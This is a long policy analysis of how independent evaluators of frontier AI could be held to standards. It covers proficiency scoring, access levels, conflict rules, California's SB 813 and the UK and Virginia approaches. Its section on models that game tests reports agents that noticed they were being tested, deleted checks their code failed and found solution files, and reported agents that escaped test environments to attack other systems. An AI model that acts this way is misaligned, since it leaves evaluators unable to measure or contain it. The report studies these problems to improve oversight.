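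### A proficiency test, worked through

Other kinds of laboratory check reproducibility through proficiency testing. An organiser gives several laboratories the same item, each reports a result with its uncertainty, and the organiser compares the results. Organisers often compare each result with a reference value, but the same arithmetic works for comparing two laboratories with each other.

Suppose laboratories A and B both test one version of a chatbot for harmful replies. A finds 50 failures in 200 trials, which is 25%, plus or minus 6.0 points. B finds 30 in 200, which is 15%, plus or minus 4.95. Both margins are at 95% confidence, and for simplicity all the trials are independent. The organiser calculates a score called *E*_n, the difference between the results divided by the root of the summed squared uncertainties:

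*E*_n = |25 − 15| / √(6.0² + 4.95²) = 10 / 7.78 = 1.29

A score above 1 means the laboratories disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow. If both had measured the same thing with only random error, a gap this large would occur only about once in 85 comparisons. Something else differs between them, perhaps the wording of the prompts or the strictness of the graders.

Both laboratories go back and estimate how much their results move when they vary the prompts and the graders. Each arrives at 8 points. Independent errors add as squares, so A's uncertainty becomes √(6.0² + 8²) = 10.0 points and B's becomes √(4.95² + 8²) = 9.4. The score is now:

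*E*_n = 10 / √(10.0² + 9.4²) = 10 / 13.7 = 0.73

The wider margins bring the laboratories' results into agreement, but they also make it harder to tell whether a chatbot passes. Suppose a scheme sets a limit of 20% failures. With its original margin, B could report a range of 10.1% to 19.9% and declare a pass. With the wider margin, the range is 5.6% to 24.4%, and B can no longer say whether the chatbot passes. More trials would not solve this. If each laboratory ran 20,000 trials and found the same rates, the uncertainty would still be about 8 points each, because almost all of it comes from the method. To narrow the range, the laboratories have to agree on how to prompt and how to grade.

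A laboratory can always pass on *E*_n by claiming to be very uncertain, which an organiser can prevent by setting a maximum uncertainty before the test. The score also does not reveal errors that both laboratories share. If A and B use the same lenient judge model, they may agree closely on a figure that is too low, so the organiser should include some transcripts that experts have already graded.

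Finally, the laboratories have to receive the same item, which is harder to arrange with AI than with water samples from one bottle. The network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A provider can also change its configuration without the evaluator noticing. The organiser would need a frozen version of the model, served from one place or from files that each laboratory can verify, and a record of every filter and setting.

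### Models that recognise or game the test

The agents in the joint exercise sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. Singapore's team, which graded the English tasks, counted at least two such cases for one agent and five for the other. In one case, the task was to invent a fake identity and apply for a US social security number. The agent complied, and added that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically".

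Seven cases in 312 runs would barely change a pass rate, but they include only the agents that wrote down their suspicion. According to the network's guidance, an agent may be aware of a test without saying so, and measuring unspoken awareness is still an open line of research. The error could also go in either direction. An agent that helps with a fraud because it believes the victims are fictional looks more dangerous than it is, while one that refuses because it suspects an examiner is watching looks safer than it is, which is the more serious error in a safety test.

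Some of the simulated tools in the exercise did not work like the real ones, and Seah and colleagues concluded that better imitations would give agents fewer clues that they are being tested. Realism has limits, because a laboratory cannot let an agent send real fraudulent emails, and more capable agents may notice smaller imperfections.

Gaming does not always look like deceit by the model. A developer may have trained the model on a public benchmark's questions, so that the score partly reflects memory. Models also search for answers online, delete checks that their code fails, or find solution files left in the test environment. The network's remedies are to cut off internet access where the task does not need it, isolate the test environment and scan transcripts for cheating. Isolation works only if the model cannot escape it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes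 how NIST launched an evaluation programme that uses blind test data after reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Blind data, meaning test questions kept secret, prevents models from answering from memory. It does less to stop a model from recognising a test, because an unfamiliar question can still look like an exam. Secrecy also makes reproducibility harder to check, because outsiders cannot rerun a test without its questions. A scheme can publish the procedure and keep the questions private, but it then needs a trusted body to store the questions, give them to approved laboratories and replace them when they leak.

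### How far written guidance goes

NIST took comments on a draft of AI 800-2, its main guidance on language-model benchmarks, until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge", and the document is for voluntary use. The network's own guidance for outside evaluators, published in July, built on AI 800-2 and still linked to the draft.

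The network's document advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, and to check automated graders against human ones on a representative sample. Evaluators should keep complete logs, including the exact version of the model and the code. They should also keep the questions they use to adjust prompts separate from those that produce the final score. As a starting point, the network suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final run. It considers tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes, because the score then overstates the model's performance.

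An accreditor could turn much of this guidance into a checklist, but it covers only existing automated tests that mainly measure ability. It doesn't explain how to build a test or interpret its results. It also leaves out red teaming, studies of how much AI helps a person do something harmful, and tests of how often a model refuses or how it tends to behave. A laboratory that wanted to check whether a chatbot refuses to help with chemical weapons would find useful advice on logging and statistics, but no agreed method. The guidance also doesn't settle which steps an evaluator with little money should take first.

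### A maturity scale

The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in 2024 that the science was too new for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. The institute matched the strength of its conclusions to the effort spent on testing. A few days of quick automated tests could flag a possible concern with low confidence. Meaningful conclusions needed one to two weeks of work, including manual attempts to draw out the model's abilities, and the deepest assessments needed several weeks of expert red teaming.

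Time spent is a rough guide to a method's readiness, because a month of expert work can still produce a result that nobody else can reproduce. A scheme's designers can instead grade the method by what evaluators have shown about it, and limit the statement accordingly. To reach a level on this scale, a method must also meet the conditions of every level below it.

| Level | What evaluators have shown | Strongest statement they may make | AI methods at about this level, December 2026 |
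|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Exploratory | Skilled people probed the system without a fixed procedure | "We got the system to do this." If they found nothing, they may say only that they tried | Open-ended red teaming |
| 1. Documented | A written procedure, scoring rules fixed before the final run, and full logs | "On this date, this version scored 62% on this set of tasks" | Fraud and leakage tests on agents, with a single run per task; METR's judgement tasks |
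| 2. Repeatable | Repeat runs, a margin that counts variation between tasks and between attempts, and graders checked against people | "By our procedure, this version scores 62%, plus or minus 5 points", or "it scores higher than the last version did" | Question benchmarks analysed as NIST proposes; hacking puzzles with repeated attempts |
| 3. Reproducible | Several laboratories tested the same system, and their results agreed with uncertainties below a maximum set in advance | "This version meets the limit", if the whole range lies on the right side of it | None of the chatbot or agent tests above; face-recognition tests with published methods are more likely candidates |
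| 4. Predictive | Test results matched what happened in real use, and experiments found no sign that systems behave differently under test | "Under these conditions of use, the failure rate is below this limit" | None of the methods above |

At every level, the wording of the statement has to match the tasks. Even if a laboratory brought a set of chemistry exam questions to level 3, the statement would still be about exam questions. A reader who wants to know about weapons needs separate evidence that exam scores track the ability to make them.

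A method's level also affects which kind of approval makes sense. A laboratory with a level 2 method has a reasonable case for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 if it reports only a measurement and no verdict. Product certification needs level 3, because the pass decision should not depend on which laboratory the developer hired. Laboratories A and B from the proficiency test show how strict level 3 is. They disagreed with their first margins, so the method stayed at level 2. They agreed with the larger margins, but if the organiser had set a maximum uncertainty of 7 points, both would have exceeded it and the method would still be at level 2.

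Methods can also drop down the scale when the systems under test improve. METR's earlier suite gave usable estimates for weaker models, but stronger models completed so many of the tasks that the results began to depend on the choice of analysis, even though the procedure had not got worse. An accreditor approving a method should therefore record which models the evidence came from, and ask for new evidence when a newer model completes nearly all the tasks.

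## Writing minimum requirements for evaluators

An accreditor that has approved a test method still has to decide what to require of the people who use it. A standard for evaluators or their methods, rather than for the AI systems they assess, is a meta-standard. ISO/IEC 17025 is a meta-standard for laboratories of every kind, and most of it would suit an AI testing laboratory, but it leaves a gap because AI evaluators depend on the developers whose models they test. A laboratory testing a car's control unit has the unit and can test it however it likes, whereas an AI evaluator usually reaches the model through a connection that the developer controls, learns only what the developer chooses to share, and may have signed an agreement that limits what it can publish. Requirements written specifically for AI evaluators mostly deal with this dependence.

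### What evaluators, researchers and developers have proposed

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose founding members include METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, has published a standard for evaluators called AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI for the Commission, endorsed the standard's key provisions. AEF-1 sets conditions on independence, access and transparency, and has a checklist for each evaluation. Evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, so a completed one is only the evaluator's own claim.

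In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, the association published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed when it appeared, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The count had passed 200 by the time of Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, which also reported that California had just enacted standards for evaluators. The signatories set out five minimum conditions:

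1. Frontier developers should not own or govern their evaluators, or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company should take in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms of work, with only limited redactions.
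4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, whether by lawsuit or by cutting off funds.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

Many signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain work from the letter, although its restrictions would also apply to them. Most of the burden falls on developers, and an accreditor of evaluators cannot order a company to open its systems. But the accreditor can forbid an evaluator from issuing an accredited report when the developer refused something the test needed.

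The developers' position is in Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry association of frontier developers. It treats outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work and never a replacement, and leaves the developer to choose when assessors come in and how deeply they look. The report gives them three functions:

- *Confirmation*: the assessor checks the developer's own work, by rerunning tests, reviewing their design, or tracing the argument from results to the safety conclusion. An assessor might ask whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology.
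- *Robustness*: the assessor applies its own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards.
- *Supplementation*: the assessor lends the developer expertise or extra hands.

An evaluator doing supplementation works as a contractor, so a meta-standard should stop it from presenting that work as an independent check. The rest of the report overlaps with the researchers' letter on independent judgement, clear methods and relevant expertise. The main disagreement is over who decides. The signatories want every frontier developer to admit evaluators on fixed terms, while the developers' association supports assessment "in appropriate contexts". Companies have since moved some way towards the signatories' position. In September 2026, executives of six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according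 to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

### Nine requirements and the evidence for each

Existing documents already contain usable wording for most of what a meta-standard needs.

1. *Staff competence.* The Frontier Model Forum asks for technical skill combined with "domain expertise relevant to the risks being evaluated", such as a biologist for biological weapons. An assessor from the accreditation body would read training records, check who did what on past evaluations and watch staff at work. Few evaluators can cover everything from mental health to cybersecurity, so the scope of approval should name the areas that the staff can handle.
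2. *Documented methods.* Canada's AI Safety Institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, wants disclosures that "enable replication by other evaluators (where feasible)". The evidence is a written procedure and scoring rules that predate the final run. A good check is to have a colleague who took no part in the evaluation repeat some of it from the documents alone.
3. *Access to the model and to company information.* AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The assessor needs the contract, a list of the model versions and interfaces provided, and a log of requests that the developer refused.
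4. *Protection of what is learned.* Under the confidentiality rules that METR (2026) published in February, only researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or see its output, and staff refer to unreleased models by codename. An assessor can compare the list of people with access against the project team, and read the log that METR keeps of slips and near misses.
5. *Control over publication.* The letter allows developers only "a time-limited redaction process", on listed grounds. Evidence would include the contract's publication clauses, the draft that the developer saw, the published version, and a reason and expiry date for each redaction.
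6. *Disclosure of conflicts.* AEF-1's wording is: "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." The assessor should see a signed declaration from each member of staff, the list of funders, and records of anyone who stepped aside.
7. *Records.* Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, recommend "audit trails to record who connected to servers and what they did". The same discipline should apply to results. An assessor can pick one figure from an old report and ask the evaluator to trace it back to the transcripts, the model version and the grader.
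8. *Complaints.* The five conditions in the letter do not include a complaints procedure, but ISO/IEC 17025 does require a documented process for receiving, evaluating and deciding on complaints. A developer might dispute a score, or a member of the public might find an error. The assessor would read the complaints register and check that whoever decided each case had not done the disputed work.
9. *A statement of what was not tested.* Canada's institute wants readers to be able to judge the "quality and limits of the evaluation". For the invented chatbot, this might read: "We did not test version 4.1 in any language except English, with its filters off, or with outside tools connected." The assessor would compare the test plan with the report and ask about any planned test that disappeared.

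An accreditor's assessor bound by confidentiality can read the contract for an evaluation, which is an advantage over outside critics. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to real evaluation projects, but had to infer access and independence from outward signs because the contracts were not public.

### Where the wording leaks

Conflict-of-interest rules depend on the questions used to check them. AEF-1's checklist covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the form was still no. Bak-Coleman's source for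 the talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so AEF-1's general disclosure clause appears to have worked where the checklist question failed. But an assessor with a long queue will probably check the form rather than read the disclosures.

This is easy to fix because other fields already have suitable wording. The journal PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. American heart associations treat a tie to a competitor's product as relevant. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

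AEF-1 is also looser about competitors. Its condition on control is that the system provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." A rival of the provider could have such control without breaching it, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the rival held. OpenAI named the interpretability company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, so the case shows only that a buyer has reason to ask whether a competitor controls the evaluator.

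The hope of future access also puts pressure on evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears evaluators say they "have to be careful" so that companies let them back in. A declaration of interests cannot remove this pressure, so it is a matter for supervision, as is payment by developers.

The publication rule has a different weakness, which is that a published report can still be redacted. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data for the November report, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the speed-up in Anthropic's research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check,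 as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. He said the redactions were made because the material was commercially sensitive and could give competitors a roadmap for going faster.

Both reasons arguably fit the grounds the letter permits, which include intellectual property and public safety, so a developer could follow the letter's rule and still remove most of the evidence. A stronger rule would require the evaluator to state beside each redaction whether the redacted material supports or weakens the published conclusion.

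### How much access is enough

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Access can be appropriate by being best practice, state of the art, or more innovative than either, but the code does not define what these terms mean in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, each matched to one of these terms.

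| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer shares | Term in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the output | Minimal, such as a list of safety measures | Best practice | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2, grey-box | See some internal signals, and retrain the model on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as testing methods and how well the filters perform | State of the art | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
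| AL3, white-box | Examine and change the model's internal states, and retrain it in any way | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | More innovative | Step changes in ability, or when the release decision depends on the result |

The matching is their own interpretation, and they expect it to change as practice improves. The levels are easy to confuse with the four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which rate how thorough the whole audit is.

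Time matters as much as access. The code calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that fail. Short deadlines also make company documents less useful, because evaluators may not have time to read them.

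The case for deeper access is clearest with log-probabilities, which give the model's probability of producing each possible next word fragment. Suppose an agent must answer a dangerous request with one word, "approve" or "refuse", and approves 2% of the time. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing an approval (0.98^50), and would need about 3,000 attempts to measure the rate to within half a percentage point. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 2% from a single attempt. The evaluator still needs to test many different requests, because results vary between tasks, and the method works only for short answers.

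The same figures can reveal the developer's secrets. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments might calculate all 100,000 scores from an internal list of only 4,000 numbers, using a fixed linear formula. Only about 4,000 complete sets of scores can then be mathematically independent, so anyone who collects 5,000 sets can work out the length of that list, known as the model's width, which developers may keep secret. The developer could add noise to the scores or limit the number of queries, but either would reduce the precision that makes the access useful to the evaluator.

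### Matching access to security risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tried to map these trade-offs systematically. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project. Their access–risk matrix sets six types of access, from ordinary queries to the developer's computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

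- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

The paper gives each combination an indicative severity rating, then lists technical, procedural and contractual safeguards for each risk and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. A scheme could use the matrix to decide which safeguards to require before granting each type of access, so a small evaluator running only black-box tests would not need the same security as one that handles model weights.

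Hurel and colleagues adopted the AL1 to AL3 labels but sorted some items differently. They put the model's raw written reasoning and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues count raw reasoning as black-box access and the system prompt as minimal information. A contract that promises "AL1 access" should therefore name the document it follows or, better, list the items it covers.

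Shallow access also carries security risks. METR (2026) reported two incidents that fit RUSI's categories of stolen credentials and accidental exposure. In March 2026, attackers took an access key for public models from a researcher's personal cloud server and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of computing and the developer had provided the credits for free. In May, METR accidentally left a database containing some sensitive model output exposed while other attackers were probing its systems. An outside security researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no evidence that the attackers had used it.

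METR already had an outside audit of its security controls, the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). A Type 1 report covers whether controls are suitably designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. METR's report described its main evaluation platform, but the March theft went through a server outside that platform. An assessor should accept such a report as evidence and also ask where staff do their work.

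Requiring that evaluators get the same access as a developer's employees may work better than specifying access levels. A draft EU rule on the Commission's inspections would cover every level of access a provider gives its employees, along with model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to Future of Life Institute (2026). The researchers' letter uses the same benchmark for outside evaluators. This benchmark is easier to keep up to date, because the evaluator's access expands whenever the developer's risk team gets a better tool. It also requires the strongest security from the evaluator.

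### Which requirements depend on a settled method

Some minimum requirements apply to any evaluator today, and others make sense only once laboratories agree on how to test. To tell them apart, a scheme's designers can ask whether an assessor could check the requirement on an evaluator that does only open-ended red teaming, which has no fixed procedure. An assessor can check that evaluator's contracts and conflict declarations without knowing the correct test result, but can't check its pass mark, because there is nothing to compare the result with.

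Applied line by line, the test splits several requirements in two.

| Subject | Can apply to any test method | Needs a settled method |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Named people with relevant qualifications, within a stated scope | Satisfactory scores in proficiency testing |
| Methods | For open-ended work, a full log; for a fixed test, written rules that predate the final run | Results that agree with other laboratories', within a maximum uncertainty |
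| Access | A published account of the access received and refused | A fixed minimum of access for each kind of test |
| Confidentiality and publication | Limits on who sees what; a reason for each redaction | – |
| Independence | Declared conflicts; no payment that depends on the findings | – |
| Records and complaints | Traceable results; a fair procedure for disputes | A ruling that a disputed score is wrong because it differs from the accepted value |
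| Limits | A list of what the evaluator did not test | A minimum share of the risk that the tests must cover |
| Verdict | None; the evaluator reports only what it found | A pass mark |

The developers' association gives a practical reason for holding back the items in the right-hand column. Without technical standards, evaluators design and analyse their studies differently, so their results are hard to compare. If the pass mark in the proficiency-test example had been 20%, the chatbot's developer could have passed by hiring laboratory B instead of A.

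An honest, well-documented evaluator can meet every requirement in the middle column while running a test that measures nothing useful. Disclosure helps other experts spot a poor test, but a customer who sees only the word "accredited" may assume that someone has approved the result. An approval based on the middle column should therefore state that it covers the evaluator's conduct, not its test methods.

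## Whether to set requirements before the test schemes exist

California has chosen to approve AI evaluators before any evaluation scheme exists for them to work under. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency the job of designating these evaluators, which the law calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). Britain and Virginia considered similar steps but held back, because the British government thought the market was too young and the sponsor of Virginia's bill feared losing federal money.

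### The text of SB 813

Under the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must write application requirements for IVOs, criteria for choosing them, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation by 1 January 2028. It must publish the requirements and criteria with a notice that doing so does not mean the state endorses any AI system. The law sets no date for opening applications or designating anyone, so the scheme is at the first of the six stages.

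An applicant must submit:

- its qualifications;
- enough information for the agency to apply its criteria;
- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use;
- documents that let the agency check the application.

SB 813 lets applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, which keeps the state out of a technical dispute that nobody could settle in 2026. But unlike accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the bill includes no check that applicants have validated those methods.

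When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO can assess an AI system's risks and identify the metrics and methods for doing so, has staff with enough expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company it assesses. The company may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. Because the agency only has to "consider" these points, it is unclear whether every IVO must satisfy all of them. Only the criterion on assessing risks covers methods, and the law gives no guidance on what makes a method good.

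The suspension procedures must cover six matters:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentation in the application, audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The state will not write standards, so the agency will have to decide which standards are "appropriate". The list does not include using an outdated test method, although the agency could perhaps treat persistent use of one as a sign of incompetence.

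Each IVO must also report every year on its methods, its funding and governance, and any changes to what it said in its application. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. An IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

The law expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California, so nobody has to hire an IVO. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make anyone liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact of an audit "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant to the case but does not decide it. That clause covers whether an audit took place, not its result, and it does not specify that an IVO must have done the work. It cannot apply until someone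 identifies a standard. The agency must "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes its criteria, and it must hold working groups on identifying standards. Those groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The law's definition of an IVO may cause trouble for the specialists who test frontier models. It defines an IVO as a kind of "AI auditor", and an AI auditor as someone who audits the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures whether a model can help with cyberattacks does not audit those controls. Under another clause, IVOs need not carry out compliance audits to register, which suggests that legislators wanted such laboratories to qualify, but the agency will have to reconcile that clause with the definition.

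### From standards for AI to criteria for evaluators

Earlier versions of the bill gave evaluators' verdicts far more legal force. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as granting civil immunity for harms from AI certified by a private organisation that the Attorney General had designated. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows that legislators softened this from a defence against liability to a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Those drafts would have rewarded developers for passing a private body's tests before anyone knew whether the tests predicted harm. If a test was bad, injured people would have found it harder to win compensation.

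By June 2026 the bill had a different design, in which a new state commission would have written two levels of standards for AI systems. The minimum standards would have covered compliance with state law, and the advanced standards would have described systems that "substantially exceed" it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) contains the text and the arguments over it.

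| | June 2026 draft | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the system | A seven-member commission, to be set up by 1 July 2027 | The Government Operations Agency |
| What the state writes | Minimum and advanced standards for AI systems, and criteria for evaluators | Criteria, application requirements and suspension procedures for evaluators |
| Who proposes the methods | The commission, which would also take proposals for advanced standards from outside experts | Each applicant |
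| What an IVO is expert in | Judging whether a system substantially exceeds the minimum | Assessing a system's risks, and identifying metrics and methods for that |
| Trial runs | The commission could run voluntary pilots of its standards | No provision |
| Labels | Each standard had to show its date and the type of AI it covered | No equivalent for criteria or designations |
| Review | At least once a year | "Regularly" |

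The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June version unless legislators amended it. It argued that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber also said the bill did not make clear whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure, with public comment and court review. TechNet, another trade association, opposed the bill outright. It pointed to a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot in Connecticut, and warned that developers could face technically incompatible sets of "best practices".

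On 24 August legislators removed the commission and both levels of standards from the bill. The next day the Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed the change in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, but still opposed the bill. The Alliance's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, whose systems IVOs might assess. It thought that legislators should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before regulating the verifiers, and it preferred that companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems.

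The Alliance's more damaging criticism was that would-be evaluators need not show any minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation under a recognised system, or independent validation of their methods. It also asked how a court would know which standards counted as "identified", and feared that companies would buy audits in case a jury held the lack of one against them.

The industry's objections are hard to satisfy together. In a 2025 letter, the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations opposed a different auditing bill, partly because AI auditors had no professional standards, no certification and no one to hold them accountable. The committee's staff listed several California bills that had failed or lost their auditing requirements, and took the letter as a possible explanation. They concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit.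 In 2026 the Alliance argued that such a framework was premature because the state had not required any audits. A legislature that accepted both arguments could neither require audits first nor create the framework first. The Alliance did not sign the 2025 letter, so it has not contradicted itself, and its complaint about missing qualifications holds whichever comes first.

### The executive order and the November recommendations

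Newsom shortened the timetable nine days after signing. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he did so after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. He had vetoed a tougher bill two years earlier.

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September 2026, sets three dates:

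- 16 November 2026 for recommendations on changing the state's AI safety laws;
- 1 May 2027 for the IVO application requirements, procedures and criteria, which the agency must also post publicly;
- 1 December 2027 for a separate section of the code, apparently the one that creates a register of AI auditors under the companion law AB 1405.

The order moves the deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to May 2027. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, so the agency now has four months instead of a year between the law's start and the deadline. It can begin before the law takes effect, but it also has to convene the working groups. Newsom will have left office by May, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state. If the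 agency misses the May date, the binding deadline is still 1 January 2028.

The order also changed the possible uses of a designation. SB 813 was a voluntary scheme when Newsom signed it, but he asked for advice on requiring all large frontier developers to host IVOs on site, on having IVOs verify the safety documents that developers must file, and on having them check that a "kill switch" for frontier models works. Under the order's wording, an IVO could decide which standards are adequate for verifying the safety documents.

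The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the report's results on 18 November. The report proposes that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for AI developers, and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke licences and should consider assigning evaluators to developers instead of letting developers choose.

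Legislators removed state-written standards for AI systems in August, but the standards were under consideration again within three months. The scope is narrower this time because the report covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. Some of its co-authors argue that credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to evaluate AI for other harms later. None of this is binding until legislators act, and they can introduce bills from 7 December.

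After this, the Business Software Alliance's point about order looks stronger than it did in August. The agency must publish criteria for IVOs by 1 May without knowing whether they will do optional checks on recruitment software or decide whether a frontier developer's shutdown mechanism works. Criteria strict enough for judging shutdown mechanisms could exclude almost everyone from checking recruitment software.

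### Britain began with the profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, considered three ways to improve the quality of AI evaluators, who in British usage provide "AI assurance": certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes that evaluators use, and accrediting evaluators. The government decided that the market was "not yet mature enough" for process certification and accreditation to deliver their full benefits, and began with certifying individuals.

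The government's reasons were mostly about methods. Technical standards for AI were still developing. Evaluators often tailor their service to each client, which makes general requirements hard to write. Certifying processes might suggest a consensus on best practice that did not exist, and would make it harder for firms to change their services as practice improved. The government also cited the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and many firms opt out because of the cost.

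In its first year, a consortium of professional and quality bodies was to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and map the information that evaluators need from clients. Certification or a register for individuals would come later, possibly starting with auditors. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

The roadmap named accredited management-system certification as the most feasible short-term route. Eleven weeks after it appeared, UKAS accredited BSI to certify AI management systems, because that work had a finished standard for clients and another for certifiers. Britain therefore approved evaluators only where it already had a scheme.

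Certifying individual testers first would help with staff competence, which buyers find hard to judge, but would leave most of an evaluator's independence to later rules. A code of ethics can bind a tester, but the tester's employer signs the contract that gives a developer control over publication, and the employer depends on that developer for its next job.

### Virginia turned a licence into a study

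Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), as Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced it in January 2026, would have required anyone acting as an IVO in Virginia to have a licence from the state's information technology agency. The applicant would have submitted a plan listing each risk it meant to verify, its own definition of an acceptable level of that risk, and metrics with target levels. The agency could have granted a licence for a risk only if every element of the plan was adequate to keep that risk acceptable, so an applicant whose plan was adequate for some risks would have been licensed for only those.

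The bill would have required the agency to judge whether a test predicts what an AI system does in use. No chatbot or agent test met that standard in 2026, so the agency would have had to refuse every applicant or approve plans without that evidence. California's law is easier to carry out because it requires less.

One ground for revocation was also badly designed. The agency would have had to revoke an IVO's licence if any system the IVO had verified caused material harm of the kind it was meant to guard against, although the agency could let the IVO correct the problem first. An acceptable level of risk is above zero, so a correctly verified system can still cause harm. If an IVO correctly verified 100 systems, each with an independent 1% chance a year of causing such harm, it would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one case within a year (1 − 0.99^100). The rule would therefore have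 given IVOs a reason to verify as few systems as possible.

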